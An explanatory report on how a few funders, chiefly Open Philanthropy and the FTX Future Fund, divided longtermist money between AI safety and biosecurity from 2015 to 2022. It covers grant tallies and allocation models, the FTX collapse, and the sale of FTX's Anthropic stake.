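# How a few funders and the FTX collapse shaped the balance between AI safety and biosecurity

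## The funders, the two causes and how money was divided before 2022

AI safety and biosecurity receive most of the money in longtermist philanthropy, which is giving meant to improve humanity's long-run future. AI safety means research, policy work and training that aim to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Biosecurity means work to prevent or withstand catastrophic pandemics, especially engineered ones, and excludes most of public health. The donors come largely from effective altruism, a movement that took shape around 2010 among people who wanted to find out how to do the most good with their money or careers. Some concluded that the best way was to reduce existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects.

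As technical fields, AI safety and biosecurity have little in common. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of both, lists among its biosecurity grants $3.4 million for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for new pathogens by sequencing genetic material in wastewater, and about $755,000 for a University of Pretoria study of far-UVC, a band of ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs. Its AI grants include $2.6 million for Eleuther AI to study what goes on inside neural networks, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Both causes rest on the argument that preventing a catastrophe now protects everyone who might live afterwards, so a donor who accepts the argument has to decide how to divide money between them.

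### Who the funders are

Most of that money belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist. The *AI safety funder bulletin* traces the arrangement back to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, and to Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz started in 2011. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the two organisations. Inside Philanthropy's *Open Philanthropy Project* says it started in 2014 and became independent, as a limited liability company, in 2017. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

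Open Philanthropy mostly directs money that it does not own. Its staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures and several affiliated bodies, including a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, pay for them. "Open Philanthropy gave" therefore means that its staff recommended a grant and that, in nearly every case before 2022, the money came from the Moskovitz and Tuna fortune. AI safety never received most of this money. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, counts about $2.8 billion in donations since 2017, of which $336 million, or 12%, went to AI safety. Global health has received far more.

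Two smaller funders matter for AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, supplies most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which started making grants in 2019. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts SFF's grants to AI safety projects since then at about $53 million. SFF asks several outside recommenders how much they would value each further dollar to each applicant, and combines their answers to choose its grants. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes small grants, often to individuals for some months of study or independent research. Its median AI safety grant is $25,000, compared with $257,000 for Open Philanthropy. The same overview puts LTFF's total spending at about $20 million, half of it on AI safety. LTFF is not fully independent of Open Philanthropy, which provided about 40% of its money in 2022.

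The other fortune in this history came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded in 2019 and later ran from the Bahamas. Bankman-Fried had taken up effective altruism as a student and said he was earning money to give it away. In mid-2022 Forbes put his wealth at $24 billion, which NunoSempere (2022), in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*, estimated was about half of all the money then notionally committed to effective altruism. The FTX Future Fund, his longtermist grantmaker, opened in February 2022. At the start of November a leaked balance sheet showed that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held much of its wealth in a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but FTX could not pay them because billions of dollars of that money had gone to Alameda. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. A New York jury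 convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

### How a few people set a cause's share

Open Philanthropy's split between AI safety and biosecurity funding results from a series of decisions, each of which limits what the next person can do, and nobody votes on the split itself.

Moskovitz and Tuna decide how much money is available in total. They intend to give away most of their wealth, but they don't have to give a set amount each year, and the value of their shares varies widely. NunoSempere plotted Open Philanthropy's spending against Moskovitz's estimated fortune and saw little correlation. A commenter saw a fairly strong correlation in the same plot, with 2018 as the only real outlier. Either reading is defensible with so few years of data. The two donors are also close to decisions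 about how the money is spent. Wikipedia's *Open Philanthropy* lists five board members in 2025: Tuna (chair), Moskovitz, investment adviser Divesh Makan, Karnofsky, and chief executive Alexander Berger.

The organisation's leaders then divide the total between portfolios. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy alone until 2021, when Berger became co-chief executive and took charge of global health and wellbeing, while Karnofsky kept the longtermist side. Leaders choose causes by importance, neglectedness (how little attention others pay) and tractability (how much a funder can do about it), according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025). These criteria leave plenty of room for judgement, and some early choices also had other motives. Open Philanthropy (2022) recalled that it picked its first US policy causes in 2014 and 2015 partly to get experience with a variety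 of causes.

The personal convictions of a funder's leaders matter a lot. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger says he at first doubted that work on AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought, and that the pace of AI progress has since changed his mind. He did not run the longtermist portfolio in those years, so his doubts did not set its budget. If he had run it, the AI budget might well have been different.

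Programme leads then propose a budget for their cause and apply the funding bar, the lowest expected value for money at which they will still make a grant. Daniel Dewey was the first programme officer for AI risk, and Luke Muehlhauser later led the grants on AI governance and policy. Jaime Yassif was the first programme officer for biosecurity. Andrew Snyder-Beattie joined in 2019 and now runs that programme. Nick Beckstead worked across the longtermist causes, and Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2018)* lists him as the investigator of a $5.2 million grant. He later left to run the FTX Future Fund, so the rival fund was also led by someone from the same small office.

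In principle, a funder should divide money between causes so that the last dollar does equal good in each. If another dollar would achieve more in biosecurity than in AI safety, money should move to biosecurity until it no longer would. Coefficient Giving describes this "marginalist" approach as its historical way of working, within causes and sometimes across them. A simple model shows how much the approach leaves to opinion. Suppose that spending x dollars on AI safety yields a benefit of a·log(x), and spending y dollars on biosecurity yields b·log(y), where a and b stand for how much the funder thinks each cause matters. The last dollars do equal good when a/x = b/y, so the ratio of the budgets is x/y = a/b. A funder who comes to think that AI matters twice as much as before, relative to biosecurity, should double the ratio. If returns fall off more slowly, with benefits of a·√x and b·√y,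 equal marginal returns require x/y = (a/b)², and the same change of mind quadruples the ratio. No one can measure a or b for a catastrophe that has never happened, and the shape of the curve is also unknown. The budgets therefore depend on a leader's beliefs about the two risks, and a modest change in those beliefs can produce a larger change in the budgets.

Staff time, as well as budget, limits how much a funder can give to a cause. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Open Philanthropy usually finds its AI safety grants through its own research, so a project that no staff member has time to find or investigate gets nothing, however good it is. These grants total $336 million and average $1.67 million, which implies about 200 grants. A cause with a large budget and two grant investigators can receive less in a year than a cause with a small budget and six. Coefficient Giving also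 notes that helping to create a new organisation takes far more staff time per dollar at first than renewing support for an existing one, though it can be worthwhile later. Grantmakers who are short of time therefore tend to favour fields that already have organisations able to use large grants.

Grantees adapt to what funders support, and this in turn affects later funding decisions. In 2019 Open Philanthropy granted $250,000 to a side project of some Stanford-affiliated students, a summer programme to prepare people for careers in AI safety. Its first cohort had five fellows. The programme became MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which now takes about 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety. Many alumni go on to found or join organisations that apply for grants. A leader who later surveys the field sees more good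 proposals in AI safety than before, and may reasonably take this as a sign that AI deserves more money, although earlier grants helped to produce the proposals. Open Philanthropy cultivated biosecurity in the same way, with fellowships and new institutes, so this feedback favours whichever cause got the early lead rather than AI in particular.

Organisations that work on several risks can adapt more directly, by emphasising the risk that attracts funding. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, works on both AI and biosecurity, and Open Philanthropy lists its $5.1 million general-support grant to the centre under biosecurity. Global Shield campaigns on all kinds of catastrophic risk, and its $2.3 million grant is listed under AI.

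### Worldview diversification, and what it leaves open

One formal rule, which Open Philanthropy calls worldview diversification, does shape how the total is divided. Jeremy Klemin's November 2025 newsletter for Coefficient Giving still lists it among the concepts "essential to our grantmaking". Karnofsky set it out in a 2016 essay of that name. He uses "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs, partly moral and partly factual, that favours a certain kind of giving. One worldview puts helping people alive today first, another gives great weight to animals, and in a third the size of the future outweighs everything else.

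Worldview diversification means putting substantial money behind each outlook that the funder finds plausible. A funder that instead ranked every grant on a single scale would have to decide which outlook is right. If it counted future people as much as present ones, and there may be trillions of them, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would outweigh any number of malaria nets, so the entire budget would go to longtermist causes. Nearly all of that money would be wasted if the premise were wrong. Karnofsky's reasons for diversifying included diminishing returns, since the first $50 million spent on a neglected cause achieves more than the tenth $50 million, and the value of keeping expertise in several fields in case the funder changes its mind.

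Dividing the money by moral outlook at least partly protects global health from losing funding to AI safety, but it doesn't protect biosecurity, because AI safety and biosecurity both belong to the longtermist outlook. Within the longtermist share, grants are again compared on a single scale, by how much they lower the chance of a permanent catastrophe. The disagreement there is about facts, including how likely each catastrophe is this century and how soon it might happen, whether a pandemic could kill everyone or only a great many people, and what a few tens of millions of dollars can change. Someone who thinks that transformative AI will arrive within ten years, and that a pandemic would very probably leave survivors who rebuild, will want most of the money to go to AI safety.

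A funder could still divide the longtermist share between causes, and Open Philanthropy did. The arguments from diminishing returns and from keeping expertise also support giving each of these causes some money, but they don't determine how much.

A pandemic that kills ten million people is a disaster even on moral views that give no special weight to the distant future, so a funder could also pay for pandemic work from its global health budget. Before 2022, some biosecurity money did come from outside the global catastrophic risks budget. Open Philanthropy's *Current Priorities* page, which describes an earlier set of categories, lists "science supporting biosecurity and pandemic preparedness" under scientific research instead of global catastrophic risks. Any figure for biosecurity funding therefore depends on whether it includes that portfolio.

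### Open Philanthropy's grants from 2015 to 2021

Open Philanthropy publishes its grants in a database, and several people have tried to use it to total the grants by cause. The *Historical EA funding data* tally, from 2022, dates the first longtermist grant to 2015. It also found that the downloadable file gives each grant only one label and puts most AI grants under "Longtermism" instead of "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, also from 2022, found only three grants under the AI label in the file, compared with 107 on the website.

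The error changes which cause appears to have grown faster. Using the labels as downloaded, yearly biosecurity grants grew by about $3.9 million a year between 2015 and 2021, while AI grants grew by about $3.1 million. With the missing grants restored, *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* puts the growth in AI grants at $9.3 million a year.

That analysis fits a straight line to the yearly AI totals and projects $105 million for 2025. Working back from that projection puts the line at about $31 million in 2018, the middle year, or roughly $216 million over the seven years, in 2020 dollars. The same kind of regression on the two biosecurity labels, the main programme and the supporting science, gives growth of about $4.8 million a year, also in 2020 dollars. If biosecurity funding also started near zero in 2015, it totalled about $100 million over the period. The table compares the two lines and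 lists the awards that make single years misleading.

| Year | AI safety, fitted line ($M) | Biosecurity, fitted line ($M) | Large multi-year awards made that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3 | 0 (assumed) | |
| 2016 | 12 | 5 | |
| 2017 | 22 | 10 | AI: OpenAI, $30M. Biosecurity: Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, $16M |
| 2018 | 31 | 14 | |
| 2019 | 40 | 19 | AI: Georgetown University, $55M. Biosecurity: Johns Hopkins, $19.5M |
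| 2020 | 50 | 24 | |
| 2021 | 59 | 29 | AI: Georgetown, about $39M; Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, $11M |

On these lines, the AI-to-biosecurity ratio for the whole period is about two to one. The columns are smoothed estimates, and the sums Open Philanthropy promised each year varied widely around them. The AI line accounts for only 42% of the variation between years. The three-year award to OpenAI in 2017, when it was a non-profit laboratory, was larger than the line's value for that whole year. The five-year award that founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown in 2019 also exceeded the line's value for its year. Two straight lines that both start near zero will also have a nearly constant ratio whatever happened, so the table cannot show whether the balance was already tilting towards AI before 2022. In NunoSempere's bar chart of the actual grants,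 AI is ahead of biosecurity in most years, which suggests that biosecurity came first in some of the years without a very large AI award.

Spreading the big awards over their terms narrows the gap. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, drew largely on Open Philanthropy's database to estimate that the movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019 and $41 million on biosecurity, each about a tenth of its giving. The AI figure is smaller than the Georgetown award alone, so 80,000 Hours must have either spread that award over several years or counted part of it elsewhere. The 2017 figures show a similar mismatch between money spent and money promised. The Centre for Effective Altruism put worldwide AI safety spending that year at about $9 million, while Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million.

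The ratio also depends on which grants count as biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's list includes sixteen pandemic-related science grants. Eleven are labeled as biosecurity and total $7 million. The other five are labeled only "Scientific Research" and total $29.8 million, including $17.5 million to the diagnostics company Sherlock Biosciences and $6.5 million to Icosavax for a COVID-19 vaccine. If all five counted as biosecurity and fell within these years, the ratio would drop from about 2.1 to about 1.7. Most tallies leave them out. For example, the 2025 update of *Historical EA funding data* (2025) counts three Open Philanthropy labels as longtermist: AI, biosecurity, and the science that supports biosecurity.

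Before 2022, Open Philanthropy gave AI safety roughly $1 to $2.50 for every dollar it gave biosecurity. The best single guess is about $2.

### How much of each field depended on Open Philanthropy

In AI safety, Open Philanthropy provided nearly 90% of the money from regular funders before 2022, by a rough estimate based on the other funders' totals. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists $53 million from SFF since 2019, about $30 million of it in 2023, and about $10 million from LTFF, $4.3 million of it in 2023. The two therefore gave at most $29 million before 2022, compared with Open Philanthropy's $216 million. Including large one-off gifts lowers Open Philanthropy's share to a little over 70%. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy and grantmaking group, $10 million in 2015. In 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received almost $20 million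 in cryptocurrency from the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and an anonymous donor, and the Future of Life Institute received about $25 million.

The estimate leaves out another cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, worth $665 million on paper. Counting it in the year it arrived would reduce Open Philanthropy's share of the field's money to less than a quarter. But hardly any of the gift reached AI safety researchers in those years, and a commenter on *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* still doubted in 2024 that the institute would spend even $30 million that year. The estimate also leaves out what AI companies spent on their own safety teams, perhaps $32 million a year across four companies by 2023. Outside researchers could not apply for that money.

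Biosecurity funding was probably more concentrated. 80,000 Hours counted $41 million for 2019. By comparison, LTFF's spending on everything other than AI has averaged between $1 million and $2 million a year, and SFF's was less than $7 million even in 2024. If all of that had gone to biosecurity, Open Philanthropy would still have supplied more than four-fifths of the longtermist money. Both funds also support other non-AI causes, so the true share was likely above 90%. Security-minded foundations outside effective altruism have long paid for some work on biological weapons, and including them would lower the share by an amount that is hard to estimate.

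Biosecurity can depend on one donor even though the world spends heavily on disease, because very little of that spending goes to the kind of work the $41 million paid for. On a loose definition that includes all efforts to prevent or soften outbreaks, the world spends something like $130 billion a year, some three thousand times as much. Health ministries and global-health donors pay for influenza surveillance, vaccine stockpiles, hospital capacity and the control of diseases that already circulate. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a guide for donors, argues that governments and traditional philanthropists spend billions on health security but disproportionately neglect the threats with the worst consequences. Founders Pledge is hardly neutral, since it has received money from Open Philanthropy and shares much of its outlook. The claim is still plausible, because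 ministries answer for the outbreaks that voters remember, and a pathogen designed to evade vaccines has no past death toll to justify a budget line.

Some biosecurity work, such as finding faster ways to make vaccines, helps against both natural and engineered viruses. Government research agencies have paid for far more of this vaccine research than any philanthropist. AI safety had no government funding on this scale before 2022. When the US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million AI safety research programme for 2023 and 2024, Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of it.

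## What FTX money added in 2022, and to which cause

For most of 2022 both fields had a second large donor. At the end of February the Future Fund (2022) announced that it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and could spend up to $1 billion. Based on the trend lines for 2021, Open Philanthropy's AI and biosecurity grants totaled about $88 million. The Future Fund also planned to fund work on economic growth, relations between great powers, better institutions and effective altruism, as well as AI and pandemics, but even its minimum was large by the standards of the two fields.

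### How the Future Fund gave money away

Beckstead, the chief executive, ran the fund at its launch with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism. Avital Balwit had joined by the end of June. Bankman-Fried funded it, with major contributions from his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. When a reader of the announcement asked how the causes ranked, the team replied that it had a "more robust interest" in neglected existential risks such as AI and biological threats than in economic growth, but that its members disagreed about the order of priority.

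A team of five can't investigate hundreds of millions of dollars in grants one at a time, as Open Philanthropy's staff do. The team's main goal for 2022 was therefore to test ways of giving that could grow very large, and it began with two experiments alongside ordinary grantmaking.

In the larger experiment, the fund let outsiders choose the grants. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead et al., 2022) describes a pilot that grew from 20 people in early April to more than 100 regrantors, each with a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. The fund set aside over $100 million for them to use over about six months. Regrantors recommended promising people or projects. Staff checked each recommendation for possible harms, conflicts of interest and bad effects on the community, and approved the grant if they found no problem, typically within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors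 for the volume and quality of their grants, and some of that pay depended on whether the fund later supported the projects they had started. More than 50 other people could recommend grants through a short form but had no budget.

The other experiment was an open call that ran for three weeks in March. The fund accepted 69 of over 1,700 applications, or 4%. The team had hoped to attract technology founders from outside the field, but most of the applications it liked came from people who already worked on these problems or belonged to effective altruism. One commenter objected that three weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to work out a fundable idea, so the result is weak evidence of whether such people exist.

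Staff also chose 25 grants and investments themselves, outside both experiments, totaling about $73 million, more than half of what the fund had given by June. The two largest were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, another longtermist grantmaker, and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups. Neither went directly to AI or biosecurity.

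### AI led by number of grants, biosecurity by dollars

By June 2022 the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It filed 76 of them, worth $20 million, under "Artificial Intelligence" and 30, worth $30 million, under "Biorisk and Recovery from Catastrophe". Biosecurity received more money through fewer grants, which averaged about $1 million each, compared with about $260,000 for AI. Community building for effective altruism received $34 million, more than either cause.

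Beckstead and colleagues also break the figures down by who found and chose the grants. The ratios below are AI dollars per biosecurity dollar. The ranges reflect that each amount was rounded to the nearest million.

| Route | AI grants | AI ($M) | Biosecurity grants | Biosecurity ($M) | Ratio | Range from rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 60 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 11 | 7 to 23 |
| Open call | 15 | 5 | 16 | 12 | 0.42 | 0.36 to 0.48 |
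| Staff-led | 1 | 5 | 3 | 18 | 0.28 | 0.24 to 0.31 |
| All | 76 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 0.67 | 0.64 to 0.69 |

Rounding also explains why the dollar columns add up to 21 and 31 instead of 20 and 30. The rounding matters most for the regrantors, whose biosecurity grants could have totalled between $0.5 million and $1.5 million.

The fund added much more to biosecurity than to AI, relative to what each field had before. Its $30 million for biosecurity in four months was about equal to the $29 million on Open Philanthropy's trend line for all of 2021. Its $20 million for AI was about a third of the $59 million on the corresponding AI trend line. Adding the fund's grants to those 2021 levels lowers the ratio of AI to biosecurity funding from 2 to about 1.3. The comparison is rough because the two funders defined biosecurity differently.

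### What the individual grants add

The fund also published many of its individual grants, each with the amount and a short description of its purpose. By late July 2022, its public lists had 112 entries worth about $91 million, or 69% of the June total. Judging by the descriptions, about 32 entries, worth some $12 million, were for AI safety, and about 19, worth some $23 million, were for biosecurity. A few entries are hard to classify, such as a grant for policy work on both immigration and pandemic prevention, but the biosecurity total is larger however they are sorted.

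The public entries include very little spending on things like food stocks or bunkers, which the "Recovery from Catastrophe" part of the fund's label could have covered. The clearest case is $32,000 for a master's student in architecture who wanted to design shelters.

The public lists also omitted some large grants. The three staff-led biosecurity awards totalled about $18 million, including a $10 million investment in HelixNano, a company developing a vaccine against all variants of Covid-19. The next two largest biosecurity entries are only $3.6 million and $2 million, so at least one award of nearly $4 million or more is missing. The single staff-led AI grant, of about $5 million, is missing as well. The lists also changed over time. A commenter on the fund's launch announcement noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which starts new charities, had been on the site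 at the end of August and then disappeared. EA Forum's *Future Fund* puts all the fund's grants at around $100 million, which is less than the June total, perhaps because it counts only part of what the fund had promised.

Much of the biosecurity money bought shares in companies. Besides HelixNano, the fund invested $3.6 million in AVECRIS, which was working on a genetic vaccine that many small sites could manufacture, and $2 million in Sherlock Biosciences, the diagnostics company that Open Philanthropy had already supported. It put another $1 million into Piezo Therapeutics, for a new way to deliver mRNA vaccines, and $200,000 into a design for cheap protective equipment. These five investments come to $16.8 million, more than half of the $30 million for biosecurity. Without the HelixNano investment, biosecurity would have received about $20 million, roughly the same as AI, and without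 all five it would have received about $13 million.

Leaving them out entirely would be too strict, since testing a vaccine is biosecurity work whether a charity or a company does it. But the fund's preference for biosecurity came from a few large bets on medical technology, not from broad support for the field's researchers and policy groups, who mostly received grants of a few hundred thousand dollars. SecureBio was one exception, receiving $1.2 million to hire staff for work on screening synthetic DNA orders, early warning of outbreaks and better protective equipment.

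### Why regrantors and staff divided the money so differently

Staff made the final choices in the open call as well as in their own grantmaking, and across the two they gave about $10 million to AI and $30 million to biosecurity. Over the same months, regrantors drawing on the same fortune gave eleven times as much to AI as to biosecurity. If the whole $132 million had been divided as the regrantors divided their share, AI would have received about $47 million and biosecurity about $4 million. The staff's division would have given about $13 million to AI and $40 million to biosecurity.

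Nearly half of the regrantors' AI money, $5 million, went to Ought, which was building a research assistant called Elicit on top of a language model. Even without that grant, regrantors gave about six times as much to AI as to biosecurity. They made 60 grants in AI and 11 in biosecurity.

The regrantors' tilt toward AI doesn't establish that they believed more strongly in AI risk than the staff did, because the staff chose the regrantors and set their budgets. If the staff picked mostly people who worked in AI safety, the tilt was partly their own decision. Outsiders can't check this because the fund kept the list of regrantors private. When a reader asked for the list, other commenters replied that applicants would flood the people named on it with requests, or tailor projects to their tastes.

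The two fields also need grants of different sizes. Someone can try AI safety research with a few months' salary and some computing time, which a regrantor could approve easily. Regrantors made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students for summer research and study, mainly in AI safety. A vaccine trial costs millions, more than most regrantors had. Staff may also have deliberately left AI to the regrantors and looked for large biosecurity projects themselves.

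Applicants also shaped the open call's split. Beckstead and colleagues had expected the call to bring in projects they would not otherwise have considered. They judged that it did so in biosecurity but did worse in other areas. Accepted biosecurity applicants included university researchers working on protective materials and on light-activated surfaces that kill viruses. The average biosecurity grant from the call was about $750,000, more than twice the average AI grant.

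One biosecurity grant gives some idea of what made regranting work. A regrantor read a paper by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to find him money to work on biosecurity policy full time. The fund approved $175,000 within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm. The grant depended on a regrantor who followed biosecurity law closely enough to come across the paper, and a network with more such regrantors would probably have made more grants like it.

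The eleven-to-one ratio therefore probably arose because the fund handed decisions to a network that included many AI safety people, and gave them budgets that suited AI safety projects. Beliefs about which risk was greater may have contributed, but the fund could have produced much of the imbalance without anyone changing their mind about either risk.

### The $500 million that went into Anthropic

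The Future Fund's figures leave out by far the largest sum that FTX put into anything related to AI. In December 2022, *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* cited a New York Times finding that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of that, $500 million was for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The total is nearly 18 times the Future Fund's $30 million for biosecurity.

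FTX and Alameda bought about 13.5% of Anthropic in late 2021 or 2022 (accounts differ). Anthropic announced the money as part of a $580 million Series B, an early funding round. Bankman-Fried led the round, and Ellison, Singh and Jaan Tallinn also took part. Anthropic then had about 40 employees and had raised $124 million in its previous round. According to Head Topics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake*, Bankman-Fried had used missing customer deposits for investments that included Anthropic.

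When FTX went bankrupt, its Anthropic shares passed to its estate, which had to turn FTX's assets into cash for creditors. By early 2024, Anthropic had issued new shares to other investors, reducing FTX's stake to about 7.8%. The stake was worth far more than FTX had paid, because Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and Google up to $2 billion. The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that a Delaware court approved a sale in February 2024, after the estate reached a compromise with FTX customers who had objected.

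The estate sold about two-thirds of the shares that March for $884 million. According to court documents cited in Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*, the main buyers were an investment company linked to the Abu Dhabi government, which bought 16 million shares for nearly $500 million, and Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried began his career, which bought nearly $100 million worth. The Block's *FTX offloads remaining Anthropic shares as bankruptcy cost surpasses $700 million* (2024) reports that the estate then sold the remaining 15 million shares for about $30 each, or just over $450 million. In total, the estate received about $1.34 billion.

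Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, FTX's old stake would have been worth about $43.3 billion, 32 times what the estate sold it for, according to *FTX продала акції Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026), from the Ukrainian financial site Мінфін. At that price, 44.5 million shares would be worth only $4.3 billion, so the valuation implies about ten listed shares for every share sold in 2024, presumably after a split. *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026) used a figure of $35 billion a few days before the listing. Neither sum was ever available to the estate, because it had customers to repay in 2024, and taxes, limits on selling and the effect of such a large sale on the price would have reduced the proceeds. The estate's plan promised most customers at least 118%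 of what FTX owed them, at November 2022 prices.

The $500 million invested in Anthropic bought equity, so it doesn't belong in a total for AI safety grants. Unlike a grant, it left the investor with an asset that could be sold, and the proceeds went to FTX's creditors. Anthropic could also spend the money on whatever its business needed, whereas a grant pays for a particular piece of work. Anthropic's announcement described equipment for studying the safety of large models, but the company was also building those models, and the computing and engineers served both purposes. AI safety researchers outside Anthropic could not apply for any of the money.

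However, Anthropic called itself "an AI safety and research company", and some of the investment in it must have paid for safety research. If only 2% of that investment, or $10 million, did so, the AI safety total would equal biosecurity's at $30 million. But the Future Fund's biosecurity total also includes investments, and a fair comparison has to treat company shares in the two fields alike or give a reason for the difference. One reason to treat HelixNano differently is that the fund invested in it for specific vaccine trials.

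| What counts | AI ($M) | Biosecurity ($M) | AI dollars per biosecurity dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund totals, June 2022 | 20 | 30 | 0.7 |
| The same, without five known biosecurity investments | 20 | 13 | 1.5 |
| Future Fund totals plus Anthropic | 520 | 30 | 17 |

The top row is the best guide to what charities and researchers in each field could hope to receive from FTX, although much of the biosecurity money went to the vaccine companies. AI is ahead in both a strict count of grants and a loose count of everything FTX paid for. None of the three counts includes FTX-linked spending on lobbying for pandemic prevention.

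### Where the fund was heading

The Future Fund announced its AI Worldview Prize on 23 September 2022, calling AI the development "most likely to dramatically alter the trajectory of humanity this century" and one of its top funding priorities. It offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for published work that changed its view of AI or improved its understanding. The fund said its interest in AI depended on some very difficult judgements that too few outsiders had examined.

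Most of the money was for changing three probability estimates. The fund used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean roughly a world in which AI systems can do any job a person can do, for $25 an hour or less.

| Claim | Fund's estimate | Estimate needed for $500,000 | Estimate needed for $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humans lose control of it and suffer extinction or a drastic loss of future potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
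| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no such prize |

According to a footnote, these were Beckstead's own probabilities and not necessarily those of the rest of the team or the donors. He said he would be willing to bet at these odds, but had not based them on a detailed model. Because entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake, the fund also arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review some entries. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting events, though mostly over short periods.

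Beckstead wrote that he thought AGI was about twice as likely to arrive in a given year near the start of the period as in one near 2100. If the yearly probability falls by half in a straight line between 2022 and 2100, and adds up to 60%, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving before 2043, which matches his estimate, and about a 42% chance of arriving before 2070. Multiplying that 42% by the 15% chance that AGI arriving by 2070 would end or cripple humanity's future gives an overall risk of about 6%. If an entrant had moved the 15% to either of the $500,000 thresholds, the overall risk would have been about 3% or 15%.

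In the simple model of giving with logarithmic returns, moving to the lower threshold would have cut AI's budget relative to biosecurity by about half, and moving to the upper one would have more than doubled it. The prize announcement gave no probability for an engineered pandemic, so these numbers show only how far a new argument about AI might have moved the ratio, not what ratio Beckstead would have wanted.

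The fund also said in the announcement that better answers could change how it allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". It had given AI $20 million by June, so spending on that scale would have been a huge increase. But the larger figure was not a budget for AI. The fund allowed that its concern with AI might be "a misguided sideshow", and a winning entry could have moved money out of AI altogether.

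The fund's plans for its grant programmes are better evidence that the balance was moving towards AI. In June the team was most excited about regranting, which favoured AI over biosecurity by eleven to one, and intended to continue it until October. It had no plans in the following months for another open call, the route that had favoured biosecurity, because reading the applications had taken about twice as long as it had hoped. Regrantors still had about $69 million of their $100 million. If they had spent the rest in the same proportions, AI would have gained about $24 million and biosecurity about $2 million, putting AI ahead by roughly $45 million to $32 million.

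They probably would not have spent it all, since more than half of them had made no grants by June. Staff could also have kept biosecurity ahead with one or two more large investments. They had about $25 million in further grants nearly ready, in unspecified areas, and were excited about two pending applications from Kevin Esvelt, whose pandemic-prevention work SecureBio was set up to support. Evidence from the months after June points modestly towards AI. The December press count put the fund's money for AI safety at $30 million, 50% more than in June, but gave no comparable figure for biosecurity.

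Entrants had been working on their entries for seven weeks when FTX filed for bankruptcy. By then the fund's team had resigned, and Beckstead added a personal note to the announcement saying that the prizes would very probably never be paid. Open Philanthropy (2022) soon said it would run its own AI Worldviews Contest in early 2023, with less prize money and different judges, partly so that entrants' existing work would not be wasted.

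## What the collapse did to biosecurity and AI safety grantees

The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter that Fortune (2022) reported, Beckstead and his colleagues warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments. The fund had no reserve, so the grants stopped when FTX ran out of money. Bankman-Fried had never set up an endowment for his giving. He told an interviewer that he paid as he went because his wealth was not liquid enough to set a large sum aside.

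The fund left some $90 million of its promises unpaid, according to a person familiar with it quoted in a Bloomberg report that Financial Advisor carried. That is about two-thirds of what the fund had promised by June, but a smaller share of its final total, because it kept making grants after June. The person did not break the figure down by cause area.

Grantees suffered four kinds of harm, and some suffered several at once.

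- **Unpaid promises.** A grantee with a binding agreement might qualify as an unsecured creditor of the bankrupt company. One with only an informal promise probably had nothing to claim.
- **Voluntary returns.** Some grantees gave money back because they believed it belonged to FTX's customers.
- **Clawbacks.** US bankruptcy law generally lets an estate recover gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it filed. The Future Fund existed for less than nine months, so all its payments were recent enough.
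- **Damaged reputation.** Grantees, and the causes they worked on, were now linked in public with a fraud.

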